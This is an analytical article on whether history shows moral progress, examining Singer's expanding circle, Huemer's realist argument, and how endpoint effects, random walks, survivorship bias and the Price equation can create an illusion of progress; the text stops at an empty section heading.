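# Survivorship and selection bias in reading moral progress from history

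## The claim that history shows moral progress, and what is inferred from it

Moral progress is change in a society's moral beliefs or practices that counts as improvement by some stated standard. The usual examples are the end of legal slavery, the decline of judicial torture and the extension of the vote to women. Many writers hold that such changes are part of a single long-run trend in which human values have moved in one direction. Some of them infer that there are moral truths which people have slowly been discovering, or that any reasoning being, perhaps including an advanced AI system, would arrive at roughly the same values.

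The definition mentions a standard because a change in behaviour counts as moral progress only if it is judged to be an improvement. For a fall in the murder rate, this means judging that fewer murders are better, which hardly anyone would dispute. Counting a decline in obedience to parents as progress would require a more contentious judgment. The definition also covers both what people believe and what they do. *Moral Teleology* (2023), by the Utrecht University philosopher Hanno Sauer, uses a similarly broad notion that includes better norms and attitudes as well as morally desirable changes in social conditions.

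Most discussion of moral progress is about the expansion of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests or standing a society treats as mattering morally. The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky described this circle as growing from the family to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals.

Trends are easily confused with convergence. A trend is a movement of values in one direction over time, in one society or on average across many. Convergence is a fall in the differences between societies' values. Suppose two societies score 20 and 60 on a scale of concern for strangers. If they score 40 and 80 a century later, there has been a trend but no convergence, because the gap is still 40 points. If they both score 40, they have converged but their average has not changed.

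Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, and antirealism is its denial. A realist who condemns slavery holds that it was wrong in ancient Athens even if every Athenian approved of it. Someone can believe that history has a moral direction without being a realist. Peter Singer, who did the most to popularise the idea of the expanding circle, was not a realist at the time.

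### Singer's expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1981) argues that human ancestors had some concern for others before they could reason, because natural selection can favour animals that help their kin and animals that return favours. Later, they began to ask each other for reasons. Suppose a member of a tribe takes nuts that others have gathered but lets nobody take hers. The others can ask why the two cases differ, and "because I gain by it" will not persuade them. She has to offer a reason that the whole group could accept, for instance that the best warriors deserve a larger share, and that commits her to a smaller share once her fighting skills fade. Singer more or less grants the cynic's objection that she chose the rule because she happens to be a good fighter, but he thinks even a show of impartiality is enough for moral argument to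 begin.

Singer argues that once someone accepts that, from an ethical point of view, her own interests count for no more than her neighbour's, she can ask why her society's interests should count for more than another society's. She can't answer "because it is mine", since her group has already ruled out that kind of answer between its own members. The same reasoning therefore applies beyond the group, and Singer sees no good place to stop until it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He compares reasoning to an escalator, because people choose whether to step on but not how far it goes. Similarly, the first people who kept count by cutting notches in a stick had no idea that this would lead to square roots and irrational numbers.

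Singer's historical support is a set of illustrations. A Greek tombstone of the fifth century BC honours a man called Pythion for killing seven enemies and also for bringing sorrow to no one, which makes sense only if enemies were outside the circle of moral concern. Plato wanted Greeks to stop enslaving other Greeks, though not foreigners. Singer also traces changes to the laws that once barred foreigners from inheriting property in many parts of Europe. The French National Assembly abolished the bar in 1790, the Code Napoléon then limited the abolition to citizens of countries that gave the French the same right, and France removed that limit in 1819. England did not give foreigners the same inheritance rights as British subjects until 1870. These cases help a reader see how the mechanism might operate, but they can't establish how often circles have widened and how often they have shrunk.

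Singer argues, with some hedging, that the direction of moral change is where reason leads rather than an accident of history. He allows that accident determines when a thinker like Socrates appears and whether anyone listens to him, and that other forces can suppress reasoning for generations. Still, he expects the standards of rational, social beings anywhere, even in a remote galaxy, to tend towards impartiality, though the constraints on that tendency might be much stronger or weaker than on Earth. In 1981 he did not think this required objective values. He thought evolved social instincts and the capacity to reason were enough to explain ethics, and he found the idea of moral truths existing apart from all living creatures mysterious. In the preface to the 2011 edition he wrote that he had become more open to that idea.

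### Huemer's argument from history to moral truth

The American philosopher Michael Huemer draws the realist conclusion. His opponents offer debunking explanations of morality, which explain why people hold moral beliefs without assuming that the beliefs are true. One such explanation is that most people think they owe special care to their own children because ancestors who felt that way left more surviving offspring. If all moral beliefs arose in ways like this, there would be little reason to trust any of them. Huemer (2016), *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, replies that such explanations cannot account for the direction in which values have changed.

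Huemer uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, promotes respect for the dignity of the individual, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Liberalization is the shift towards that outlook. He observes that nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, while illiberal views dominated most of human history.

His evidence falls under six heads:

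- War and murder. By the estimates he cites, other people caused between 10 and 30 percent of all deaths in "primitive" societies. The European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 now.
- Torture and execution. Medieval authorities could execute people for stealing cabbages, and interrogators tortured suspected witches until they named others. All of Europe and most of the world have since abolished torture.
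- Slavery. Aristotle defended it and the Bible regulated it. It is now illegal in every country.
- Racism and sexism. Women began to get the vote in large numbers around 1920, and American segregation laws lasted until the 1960s.
- Democracy. No country was a genuine democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.
- Decolonization. Nearly all the peoples under British and French rule regained independence in the twentieth century. Huemer puts the end of the British Empire down to conscience, since Britain, he thinks, had the power to hold on.

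These figures vary a lot in quality. The estimates for early violence are based on seven societies that anthropologists studied and sixteen archaeological sites. The abolition dates cover 49 selected countries and come from a Wikipedia timeline. The democracy data leave out countries with fewer than half a million people, are sparse before 1900 and end in 2010, so they only weakly support the remark that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe".

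Murder rates measure conduct rather than values, and Huemer concedes that many factors may have lowered them. His evidence for a change in values is mostly what respectable people could once say or do without disgrace. In 1804 the sitting American vice president killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks. In 1891 the historian Henry Adams wrote that war could purify as well as debase. Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved in the opposite direction.

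He does not number the steps of the whole argument, but it comes to five premises and a conclusion:

- **P1.** Over centuries, values have moved in a liberal direction on many separate issues.
- **P2.** The movement has reached nearly every society, and societies are converging on liberal values.
- **P3.** If liberalism is roughly the moral truth, and people have some reliable ability to recognise moral truths, then such a trend and such convergence are what one should expect.
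- **P4.** If moral beliefs come only from emotion, genes and culture, the trend and the convergence would be a large coincidence.
- **P5.** One should accept the best explanation on offer until a better one appears.
- **C.** So liberal values are approximately correct, and people have some knowledge of them.

The step from "societies converge on liberal values" to "liberal values are correct" needs P3 and P4, because agreement alone proves little. People once widely agreed that slavery was acceptable. Huemer supports P3 by comparing ethics to the sciences. Early societies held very different beliefs about the origin of the Earth, and today astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela give the same account of it. If ethics also has truths that people can partly grasp, he expects the same slow pattern of error, correction and agreement.

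He also proposes a mechanism for this progress. In any generation, a few people are somewhat less biased than the rest, and their moral views are usually slightly more accurate. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but thought that nobody should tolerate atheists. Such reformers tend to argue better than defenders of the status quo and are more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders. They therefore move their society slightly closer to the truth, and the next generation starts from there.

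This lets Huemer say that societies abolished slavery because it was unjust, without treating injustice as a force that pushes on lawmakers. On his account, slavery is seriously unjust and moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so people were likely to come to regard slavery as seriously unjust, and people tend to abolish what they regard in that way. The injustice of slavery makes its abolition predictable, given the tendency towards accuracy. A debunker denies that tendency, so the explanation is only as good as the case for P3 and P4 together.

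He supports P4 by arguing that biological evolution is far too slow to explain the changes, and that the changes fit together too well to be a random walk. He grants that industrial economies may have had less use for slaves, but argues that this explanation would make it a coincidence that votes for women and disgust at torture arrived in the same period.

Huemer's own figures show that P1 can hold without P2. In 1800 no country was a democracy, and now about half are. That is a clear trend, but it has made countries less alike. Slavery went from being widely accepted to being prohibited everywhere, so countries nearly agreed at the start and at the end but disagreed in between. Huemer can fairly answer that convergence takes centuries and is unfinished, but that makes part of P2 a forecast.

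Sauer rejects P2 for a different reason. He is as confident as anyone that social change is biased towards moral improvement, but he denies that moral facts are needed to explain it. On his reading of the cross-cultural evidence, societies have always shared basic values, so they did not start out in disagreement and realists have no convergence to explain. Huemer's parallel with science starts from deep moral disagreement between early societies, so he and Sauer cannot both be right about the starting point, though P1 could be true in either case.

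### How evidence can mislead by the way it arrives

P1 and P2 are claims about the past. The evidence for them is the part of the past that people can still observe, which may differ systematically from the whole. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the content of a piece of evidence affects whether anyone gathers or preserves it. Survivorship bias is the selection effect that arises when observers see only the cases that lasted.

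The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Abraham Wald worked in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. In the popular story, the American military wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most holes, and Wald told them to put it where the holes were missing. The mathematician Bill Casselman looked for evidence of this and reports in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that Wald's surviving memoranda contain calculations but no advice about armour. The reasoning, however, is authentic. Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis recalled that the military did lean towards protecting the parts with the most hits, and that Wald assumed, on good evidence, that enemy fire struck all parts of a plane evenly. If so, returning planes had few holes around the engines because most planes hit there did not return.

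One of Wald's problems, which Casselman works through, shows how large the distortion can be. Of 400 planes that set out, 380 came back: 320 without a scratch, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Someone who examined only the returning planes would count 102 hits and not one plane lost to them, and might decide that hits are harmless. Wald assumed instead that enemy fire had brought down all 20 missing planes, so that it had struck 80 planes altogether. Suppose, for simplicity, that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q. A plane in line for two hits then gets home with probability q², so the 20 planes that came home with two hits must stand for about 20/q² that were in line for two. Do the same for every number of hits, and the results have to add up to 80:

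32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85. Each hit had roughly a 15 percent chance of bringing a plane down.

Wald could make this correction because he knew that 400 planes had taken off and made assumptions about the ones that did not return. Historians of morality have no comparable total, since nobody knows how many societies there have been or what most of them valued.

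An example with invented numbers shows how a selection effect weakens the evidence for a trend. Suppose a historian would have a 90 percent chance of finding a liberal pattern in the evidence if values really had become more liberal, and a 10 percent chance if they had not. The likelihood ratio is nine to one, so a person who began at even odds should now be 90 percent confident of a trend. Now suppose selection would produce the appearance of a liberal pattern 60 percent of the time even without a trend. The ratio drops to 1.5, and the same person should be only 60 percent confident. If selection guaranteed the pattern whether or not there was a trend, the ratio would be one and the finding would be worthless as evidence, but that would not show that values had stayed the same.

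In the history of morals, selection can enter at four places, and all four bear on P1 and P2:

1. The standard of judgement. People judge past values by present ones, and present values are themselves the latest point in the series.
2. The societies that survive. Conquest and absorption have removed many societies, along with whatever they valued.
3. The records that survive. Some people left writings and monuments, and others left nothing or had what they left destroyed.
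4. The changes that people count. A group's entry into the moral circle may attract more notice than another group's removal from it.

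## Judging the past by present values

The endpoint effect is the appearance of progress that arises when people measure past values by their distance from present ones. Today's values are at distance zero from themselves, so a chart of that distance must fall to zero by the present, however values changed before then.

### How a random walk can look like progress

In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky presents the problem as a dispute between two characters. Obert points to free speech, democracy, street protests against wars and the end of slavery as evidence of progress. Subhan answers that if we judge past values only by how much they differ from present ones, values could follow a random walk, in which each step is random and no direction is favoured, and still seem to progress inevitably.

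One might reply that people don't think of themselves as the summit of morality, since they can imagine descendants who are better than they are. Yudkowsky, for example, is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, so he can easily imagine a future civilization that regards them as people and condemns ours for how it treated them. But he doesn't think this settles the matter, because the expectation of further progress may come from misreading a chart of how much past values differ from present ones. The difference shrinks century by century, but extending the line would imply that the future will differ from the present even less than the present differs from itself. That is absurd, so the downward slope can't be used to predict future values.

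A later draft on the online forum LessWrong, *Public Draft On Moral progress*, went further and denied that the past 250 years had brought any moral progress. It accepted only that there had been moral change, or value drift. Subhan's argument shows that values could look as if they were improving when they weren't, but it doesn't establish that they didn't improve.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, met the same objection when he proposed that people try to make ethical choices that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. He reports in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that readers thought it circular to call the acceptance of homosexuality progress, because this judged the past by today's standards and concluded that today was better. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, supported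 the complaint with a graph by Nico Mace, which plots the distance of random walks in high-dimensional spaces from their own positions at step 10,000. The commenter argued that a trend towards our own values would appear even if morals changed at random, though he didn't believe that they do.

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) puts the idea in numerical form. He imagines that a culture's values can vary on 26 scales, labelled A to Z, each running from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8 and treat it as a great good, while another puts it at −0.3 and thinks people ought to favour their own race. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, the 26 numbers drift with no overall direction, and each generation endorses the values it happens to have.

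### How large the effect is

Suppose there are d separate values, and that in each century every value moves up or down by a random amount that averages zero and has standard deviation s. Take one value first. The gap between its level k centuries ago and its level today is the sum of the k steps in between. Independent steps partly cancel, but their variances add, so the expected squared gap is s²·k. Adding this up over all d values gives

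expected squared distance from today = d·s²·k

and the typical distance is the square root of that, s·√(dk). With Schwitzgebel's 26 values and an invented step of 0.1 per century, the distances are:

| Centuries before today | Typical distance from today's values |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 |

The typical distance falls every century, although nothing in the model favours today's values over any others. Changing the step size would multiply all the distances by the same factor without changing the shape of the decline.

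A single history would be bumpier than these averages. If the steps follow a bell curve, the first of the twenty centuries has about a 72 percent chance of bringing society closer to where it will end up. The chance rises to 99 percent for the second-to-last century and 100 percent for the last. Over the whole period, roughly sixteen centuries would look like advances and four like setbacks, which is similar to the way many people describe moral history. With one value instead of 26, the chance for the first century would be only about 54 percent.

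The approach to present values also seems to speed up. In the table, the distance falls by about 0.1 in the first two centuries and by 0.7 in the last two, although values change at the same rate throughout. Huemer describes liberalization as a trend that has run for millennia and accelerated over the last two centuries. A random walk would give the same impression to anyone judging by how quickly attitudes become foreign as they read backwards. His dated events are better evidence of acceleration, because a walk with steps of constant size would not concentrate most of the world's abolitions in two hundred years.

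The formula ignores the fact that Schwitzgebel's scales have ends. Over twenty centuries this makes little difference, since a typical value drifts by only about 0.45. Over much longer periods the distance would level off at around 4.2, the typical gap between two societies with values picked at random. Societies in the remote past would then all look about equally different from ours, and the apparent approach toward present values would begin only later.

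The same walk looks like decline to anyone who judges it by the values at its start. Society is 0.5 away from the values of twenty centuries ago after the first century, and 2.3 away by the last. Another commenter under *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* predicts that nearly anyone from more than 500 years ago, if brought to the modern world, would admire the technology and see moral decay. Schwitzgebel expects that someone raised with Spartan warrior values, or with the plantation values of Virginia before the Civil War, would think our culture, not theirs, had gone wrong.

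If values did drift at random, though, the visitor from the past would be no more right than we are. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *For the past in some ways we are moral degenerates*, points out that random drift is neither progress nor degeneration, so values that have moved away from ours are merely different.

People in 1900 had values closer to ours than people in 1000 did, but this is very weak evidence of moral progress. We would almost certainly see the same pattern whether values had improved or had only followed a random walk, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Telling the two apart requires evidence that is more likely under one than the other.

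### Huemer's reasons for ruling out a random walk

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer says that liberalization looks "very non-random" because the changes on separate issues fit together, have kept the same direction for centuries, and have affected nearly all societies.

The mathematics of random walks weakens the evidence from coherence and from steady direction. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) applied principal component analysis to random walks. This method finds the straight line along which a set of measurements varies most, then the next such line at right angles to it, and so on. They showed that, for a long walk with far more dimensions than steps, the kth line accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first line therefore accounts for about 60 percent and the first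 two for about three quarters, even when the walk is directionless and has thousands of dimensions.

They also worked out how the walk moves along these lines. On the first line, its position follows half a cosine wave, from its highest point to its lowest without turning back. Simulated paths of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how neural networks change during training and make no claim about morals. If their result carries over to values, a historian who summarised many drifting values would find that most of the change lay along one axis, with society moving steadily from one end to the other. Attitudes to many different matters would seem to have moved together. The historian would naturally name the axis after the values of their own time.

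Schwitzgebel's model does not meet one of the conditions, because its 26 values are not far more than its twenty centuries. The exact 60 percent and the smooth curve therefore do not apply to it. This does little to help Huemer, because one line can more easily capture most of the movement when there are few values, and it captures all of the movement when there is only one.

Huemer's better answer is that the changes fit together in content as well as in timing. He contrasts liberalism with an invented doctrine, "schliberalism", which combines the unrelated claims that fetuses have rights, that pleasure is good and that breaking promises is permissible. Liberalism's commitments to the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence support each other. The main axis of a random walk would usually be a jumble like schliberalism, with some values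 moving towards respect for individuals and others away from it. If history's main axis has a short description that someone could have written without knowing how history would turn out, random drift does not explain that.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the changes were independent. If six issues moved independently, and each was equally likely to go either way, the chance that all six would move in a liberal direction is one in 64. But the issues are probably not independent. People who stop believing in natural hierarchies might turn against slavery, segregation and male-only voting together, in which case those three changes would be closer to one. The shared direction would still need explaining, but a single shift in attitudes to hierarchy could explain it, whether or not that shift was towards the truth.

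Some issues fit the trend less well. Another commenter under *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* observes that intolerance of cousin marriage has increased over at least the past century. Americans' probably exaggerated beliefs about genetic risks may explain the change in the United States. The commenter doubts that ignorance of those risks explains why many Muslim societies still accept such marriages, and suggests that strong family bonds may be useful where unrelated people struggle to build trust. Huemer could reply that a norm against a real genetic harm is not gratuitous coercion. That is reasonable, but if defenders of the trend can reclassify each awkward case after the fact, the coherence of the remaining cases is weaker evidence.

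Steady direction is weaker evidence than coherence, because some random processes also move in one direction for a long time. In a random walk with momentum, each step repeats part of the previous one and adds a new random push. If each century repeated 80 percent of the previous century's movement, about half of any push would remain three centuries later. No direction is favoured at the start, but whichever one the early steps take can last for many generations. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that momentum in a walk of limited length concentrates even more of the movement on the leading lines. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post thought momentum was a more plausible model of moral attitudes than either a plain random walk or a moral arc, and Schwitzgebel agreed it could produce the appearance of an arc. We should expect some momentum, because parents teach children and laws outlast the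 people who pass them.

The direction of moral change has not always been steady. Huemer acknowledges that people raised in strongly Christian or Islamic communities today often condemn homosexuality, but would more likely have accepted it if they had been born in ancient Greece. Acceptance therefore fell at some point before it rose again. A few centuries of movement in one direction could reflect either a real trend or one long swing of a process with momentum.

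Huemer's strongest evidence is that the changes happened across the world, because neither the endpoint effect nor momentum explains why separate societies would change in the same direction. Two unrelated random walks through 26 values usually head in directions roughly at right angles, and fewer than one pair in a hundred would head in directions within 60 degrees of each other. If ten independent societies were each equally likely to become more or less tolerant of slavery, the chance that all ten would become less tolerant would be one in 1,024. With two such societies, it would be one in four. The argument therefore depends on how many societies changed independently.

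### Standards that do not come from the present

One way to avoid the endpoint effect is to judge particular changes on their merits instead of measuring overall distance from the present, as Karnofsky does. He uses "moral progress" to mean only the changes that the reader would count as improvements, whether because they get closer to an objective truth or because they come from better knowledge and reasoning. In reply to the commenter with the graph, he said he had never claimed that today's society was morally better overall. He endorsed the growing acceptance of homosexuality and wanted more changes like it.

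The endpoint effect doesn't undermine the judgment that abolition was an improvement. A person can have good reasons for thinking slavery wrong that don't depend on when they live, and if those reasons are sound, abolition was an improvement even if it came about by luck. But a list of such improvements doesn't show that history tends to produce them. If history were a random walk, some changes would still be good, and people at the end of it would find those easy to recall.

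A historian who claims that history tends toward moral progress needs to choose a standard before looking at the results. One option is to take a single measure, such as the share of adults who can vote, and follow it in every society with records. The present then has no privileged position, and the measure can fall. Another option is to borrow the standard of someone who lived before the changes. By John Locke's standard, for example, the record is mixed. He would have welcomed toleration between Christian churches but counted the later toleration of atheists as a mistake, because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them.

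Yudkowsky sees a further difficulty with fixed standards. If progress means that people help each other more, then its highest point is a world in which everyone helps all the time, and he quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that such a life would be like ants following each other around in a circle. This is a version of the philosopher G. E. Moore's open question argument, which holds that one can sensibly ask of any proposed definition of good whether the thing it describes is good. Similarly, defining progress as more democracy doesn't explain how people acquired the ideal of democracy, since there must have been a time when nobody had it. Even if a fixed standard establishes that values moved in a certain direction, it takes a moral argument to show that the change was an improvement.

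Homicide comes closest to avoiding both problems. By Huemer's figures, the European murder rate has fallen by about 90% since 1300, and the view that fewer murders are better is an old one. A commenter on *Whither Moral Progress?* suggests that early societies already wanted peace and less violent crime among their own members, even if they never thought of reducing violent death to zero. If so, a magistrate in 1300 could have seen the fall as an improvement by his own standards. He might not have welcomed all of it, because Huemer notes that men of the past saw many more things as reasons for killing. Better policing or medicine could also have lowered the rate without any change in values.

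Deaths in war are a less reliable measure, because a single event can dominate the total. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over history. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalls the criticism that the conclusion would have been the opposite if the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war. A further commenter replies that people know far more about recent near misses than about ancient ones, so correcting only for the known ones would make the present look too dangerous by comparison. Both points seem right. The recent peace may owe something to luck, but historians can't correct for that fairly when they know so much less about near misses in earlier periods.

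### Schwitzgebel's test

Schwitzgebel proposes a way to compare the Random Walk Theory with what he calls the Arc of History Theory, on which values tend, slowly and imperfectly, to change for the better. Suppose the morally correct setting on scale A is +0.8. If the Arc of History Theory is true, cultures near +0.8 should tend to stay there, and any that move away should return. A culture that starts at −0.6 should move towards +0.8 with some reversals, for example through −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and then +0.2. Schwitzgebel calls settings that attract and hold societies "magnetic values". On the Random Walk Theory, no setting should be hard to leave, and trends across cultures should run in both directions, even if inertia keeps a single culture moving in one direction for centuries.

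To run the test, researchers would have to survey moral values in many cultures over several centuries or, ideally, millennia. They could then check whether norms about sexual purity have loosened overall or only fluctuated, and whether societies that come to value democratic representation keep valuing it. They would be looking for values that societies converge on from different starting points. They would not need to assume that present values are correct, and the values they found might not be ours.

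A commenter on *Whither Moral Progress?* suggested a simpler test, which is to count how often each moral judgment that has changed flipped between approval and disapproval. Random drift should produce more flips than a directional process does. The commenter would start as early in history as possible, since a recent change not yet reversed could be part of a random walk. But the difference in flips is small. A value that starts at neutral and drifts at random for twenty centuries, with bell-curve steps, will change sign only about twice on average, while a steady trend changes it at most once. Researchers would need many issues to tell the two apart, and momentum in the drift would make flips even rarer.

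Suppose that a society holds 26 values, and that each century they move a tenth of the way towards some target, but each value also takes a random step of 0.1. The society will approach the target but never settle on it, because the random steps keep moving it away. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that, in a space of many dimensions, a walk with this kind of pull ends up wandering at a roughly fixed distance from the target. In this example, that distance is about 1.2. A society could therefore be steadily pulled towards the moral truth and still be wrong about a good deal.

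Two separate societies under the same pull would stay about 1.7 apart. Two societies that separated twenty centuries ago and drifted with no pull would be about 3.2 apart. The gap between societies therefore distinguishes the theories, which distance from the present can't do. If societies that started far apart drew closer without influencing each other, that would count strongly against the Random Walk Theory.

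A positive result would rule out random drift, but it would not show what made the values attractive or that they were correct. François Kammerer pointed out that Schwitzgebel's two theories are not the only options, and Schwitzgebel credited him in a note added on the day of publication. One alternative is "Capitalist Dominance", on which history has an arc but not a moral one. A commenter suggested another, on which larger groups that manage to cooperate outcompete smaller ones, so that clans give way to tribes, tribes to nations and nations to universal religions. Such competition would also produce magnetic values. Schwitzgebel replied that formal models of it exist, though they depend on various assumptions.

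Some of the raw material for a test may already exist. *ProgressGym* (2024), a project that aims to help AI systems keep up with moral change, gathers 18 language models and nine centuries of historical text, from 1221 to 2022. *ProgressGym* reports that the texts reflect changes in values over time. Such a collection could help researchers score past attitudes without relying on a historian's memory for striking examples. For Schwitzgebel's purpose, they would also have to separate the texts by society, because within one society a long swing and a lasting trend can look the same.

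### The belief in moral decline

Many people see decline, though they would see improvement right up to the present day if they judged everything by present values. Schwitzgebel remarks that people have always complained about "kids these days", comparing them with a better past they have imagined, and he grants that this complicates the sceptic's argument.

The endpoint effect can also produce this complaint, if people form their standards when young and keep them. Suppose a woman of 70 settled her values at 20. In the model with 26 values, her society has since drifted about 0.36 away from her. Looking back, she would see two thousand years of movement towards the values of her youth, then movement away from them during her own lifetime. She would describe this as a long rise followed by a recent decline, although the values had no direction in either period.

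However, the complaint is often about conduct. An older person may think the young share her ideals but fail to live up to them. A flattering memory of how people used to behave would explain that belief, while drifting values do not. Such a memory would make people underrate real improvements, so it would work against the endpoint effect.

The two biases do not necessarily cancel out. Nostalgia leads people to overrate how people behaved in a past they remember or imagine, but few are nostalgic for practices such as judicial torture. The endpoint effect is largest over long periods and concerns principles, such as whether one person may own another. Most of Huemer's evidence for a change in values concerns principles of this kind over long periods.

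## Societies that survived and societies that were absorbed

The endpoint effect comes from the standard people use to judge past societies, but the selection of societies available to judge also distorts their view. Conquest and collapse have removed a great many, so anyone who traces today's societies backwards follows only the lineages that survived.

"Survivorship" can refer to survivorship bias, which is an error in reading the evidence, or to competition between societies, which is a real cause of change. Conquest, absorption, imitation and migration alter which values are common. If brutal societies keep losing wars to gentler ones, the world does become gentler, and a historian who says so is right. She is wrong only if she concludes that individual societies tend to grow gentler with time.

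### A fair walk that rises among survivors

Suppose a society has a score for some value, say how far its members trust one another. The score starts at 1. Each century a fair coin moves it up by 1 for heads or down by 1 for tails, and if the score ever reaches 0 the society falls apart for good. Three tosses can come out in eight equally likely ways:

| Tosses | Path of the score | Final score |
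|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, heads | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Heads, tails, tails | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Tails first (four ways) | 1, 0 | 0 |

The average final score over all eight cases is 8/8, or 1, the same as at the start. But the three surviving societies average 2.67, a gain of 1.67. A historian who knew only those three would count seven rises and two falls, and find it hard to believe that the coin was fair.

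If eight such societies once existed and three remain, the average score among living societies really has risen from 1 to 2.67. But a society that now scores 1 can expect no gain on average over the next three centuries, rather than a gain of 1.67, and it has a five in eight chance of disappearing.

The same thing happens in longer walks. A fair walk's chance of lasting a very long time is proportional to its distance from zero. A walk at level x that moves up to x + 1 therefore has better prospects than one that moves down to x − 1, in the ratio (x + 1) to (x − 1). Among the walks that last, the chance that a step from level x went up is

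(x + 1) / 2x

The chance that a surviving society's next step is upward is 100 percent at level 1, 75 percent at level 2, and 55 percent at level 10. Looking only at survivors makes a process with no drift appear to drift upward, most strongly near the point of ruin.

Financial economists have the same problem, because long records of share prices exist only for companies and markets that lasted. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) worked out in *Survival* that if a stock market survives, its average return looks higher near the start of the record than near the end. Survival also biases the usual long-run tests towards rejecting a random walk, and it creates a spurious link between risk and return among the securities that remain.

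The same patterns appear in the coin example. The survivors gain an average of one point in the first century and a third of a point in each of the next two. If every toss moved the score by 1 and the society started at 2, six of the eight cases would survive, with an average gain of 0.67. If every toss moved it by 2, only three would survive, with an average gain of 3.33. The societies with the most turbulent histories would seem to have made the most progress, but only because a turbulent society has to be lucky to last.

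If illiberal societies tend to die out, Brown and colleagues give a reason to discount Huemer's impression that liberalization is not random, since the survivors of a random walk also look non-random. But their result about timing supports his view, because survival makes early gains look large and later gains look small, whereas Huemer's dated events cluster in the last two centuries. Survivorship bias alone would produce that cluster only if the danger of collapse had recently become much greater.

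### When the bias applies to moral values

This applies only if the value affects survival or is correlated with something that does. Suppose the eight societies follow the same tosses with no point of ruin, and an epidemic then destroys five of them at random. The expected average of the remaining three is still 1, and it would be 1 for any other number of survivors.

The link between a society's moral practices and its survival can be indirect. Suppose that the societies that learn to work iron also happen to forbid human sacrifice. They win their wars because they have iron weapons, and the ban spreads with them even though it didn't help them win. A later observer who saw only the winners might think that societies generally give up human sacrifice as they mature.

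Survivorship bias can create a false impression of liberalization only if illiberal values made societies less likely to survive. If kindness to strangers got societies conquered, the survivors would show less movement towards kindness than societies in general. So a sceptic who wants to discount P1, the claim that values have moved in a liberal direction on many issues, needs some evidence about which values made societies less likely to survive, beyond the fact that most past societies are gone.

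### Competition as a real cause of change

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates the change that comes from some societies outgrowing others from the change that happens inside them. Give each society a score z. Let w be its growth, meaning its population at the end divided by its population at the start, and let Δz be the change in its own score. If all the societies start out the same size, then

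change in the average score = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here w̄ is the average growth. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when high-scoring societies grow more than low-scoring ones, so it measures differential success. E(w·Δz) is the average change inside societies, with more weight on those that grew more.

When some societies absorb others, average moral scores can rise even though no surviving society has changed its values. For example, if five of ten equally sized societies score 0.2 on how fully they include people of low status and the other five score 0.6, the average is 0.40. If the high scorers then absorb three of the low scorers, whose people adopt their new rulers' values, two-tenths of the population scores 0.2 and eight-tenths scores 0.6, which raises the average to 0.52.

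In the equation, two low scorers have w = 1, three have w = 0, and the five high scorers have w = 1.6 on average. The average of w times z is (2 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.6 × 0.6)/10 = 0.52. Subtracting the old average of 0.40 gives a covariance of 0.12. Since w̄ is 1 and every Δz is zero, differential success accounts for the whole rise.

| What happens | From differential success | From change within societies | New average |
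|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers absorb three low scorers | +0.12 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Nobody absorbs anyone, and every society rises by 0.12 | 0 | +0.12 | 0.52 |
| Low scorers absorb three high scorers, and every survivor rises by 0.12 | −0.12 | +0.12 | 0.40 |

A historian who knew only the averages could not tell whether they changed because some societies absorbed others or because moral views changed generally. She would also miss a case in which every surviving society became more inclusive but conquest offset the gain in the average.

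Absorption can make societies converge as well as produce a trend. Before the conquests, two people picked at random from the ten societies come from places that differ by 0.20 on average. After the conquests, the average difference is 0.13. If every society rises by the same amount instead, the average difference stays at 0.20. Huemer's P2, that societies are converging on liberal values, could therefore be true without anyone in a surviving society being persuaded of anything.

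But absorption can only spread values that some society already holds. If the high scorers absorbed everyone else, the average would reach 0.6 and stop. For it to reach 0.8, some society would have to change from within.

The split also depends on what counts as a unit. "No surviving society changed its mind" is true of societies, but the people in the three absorbed societies, or their children, did come to hold different values. They may have been forced to, or may have found the new values more attractive. The Price equation treats an absorbed society as one that failed, and does not show how its former members came to hold new values.

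### How often societies disappear

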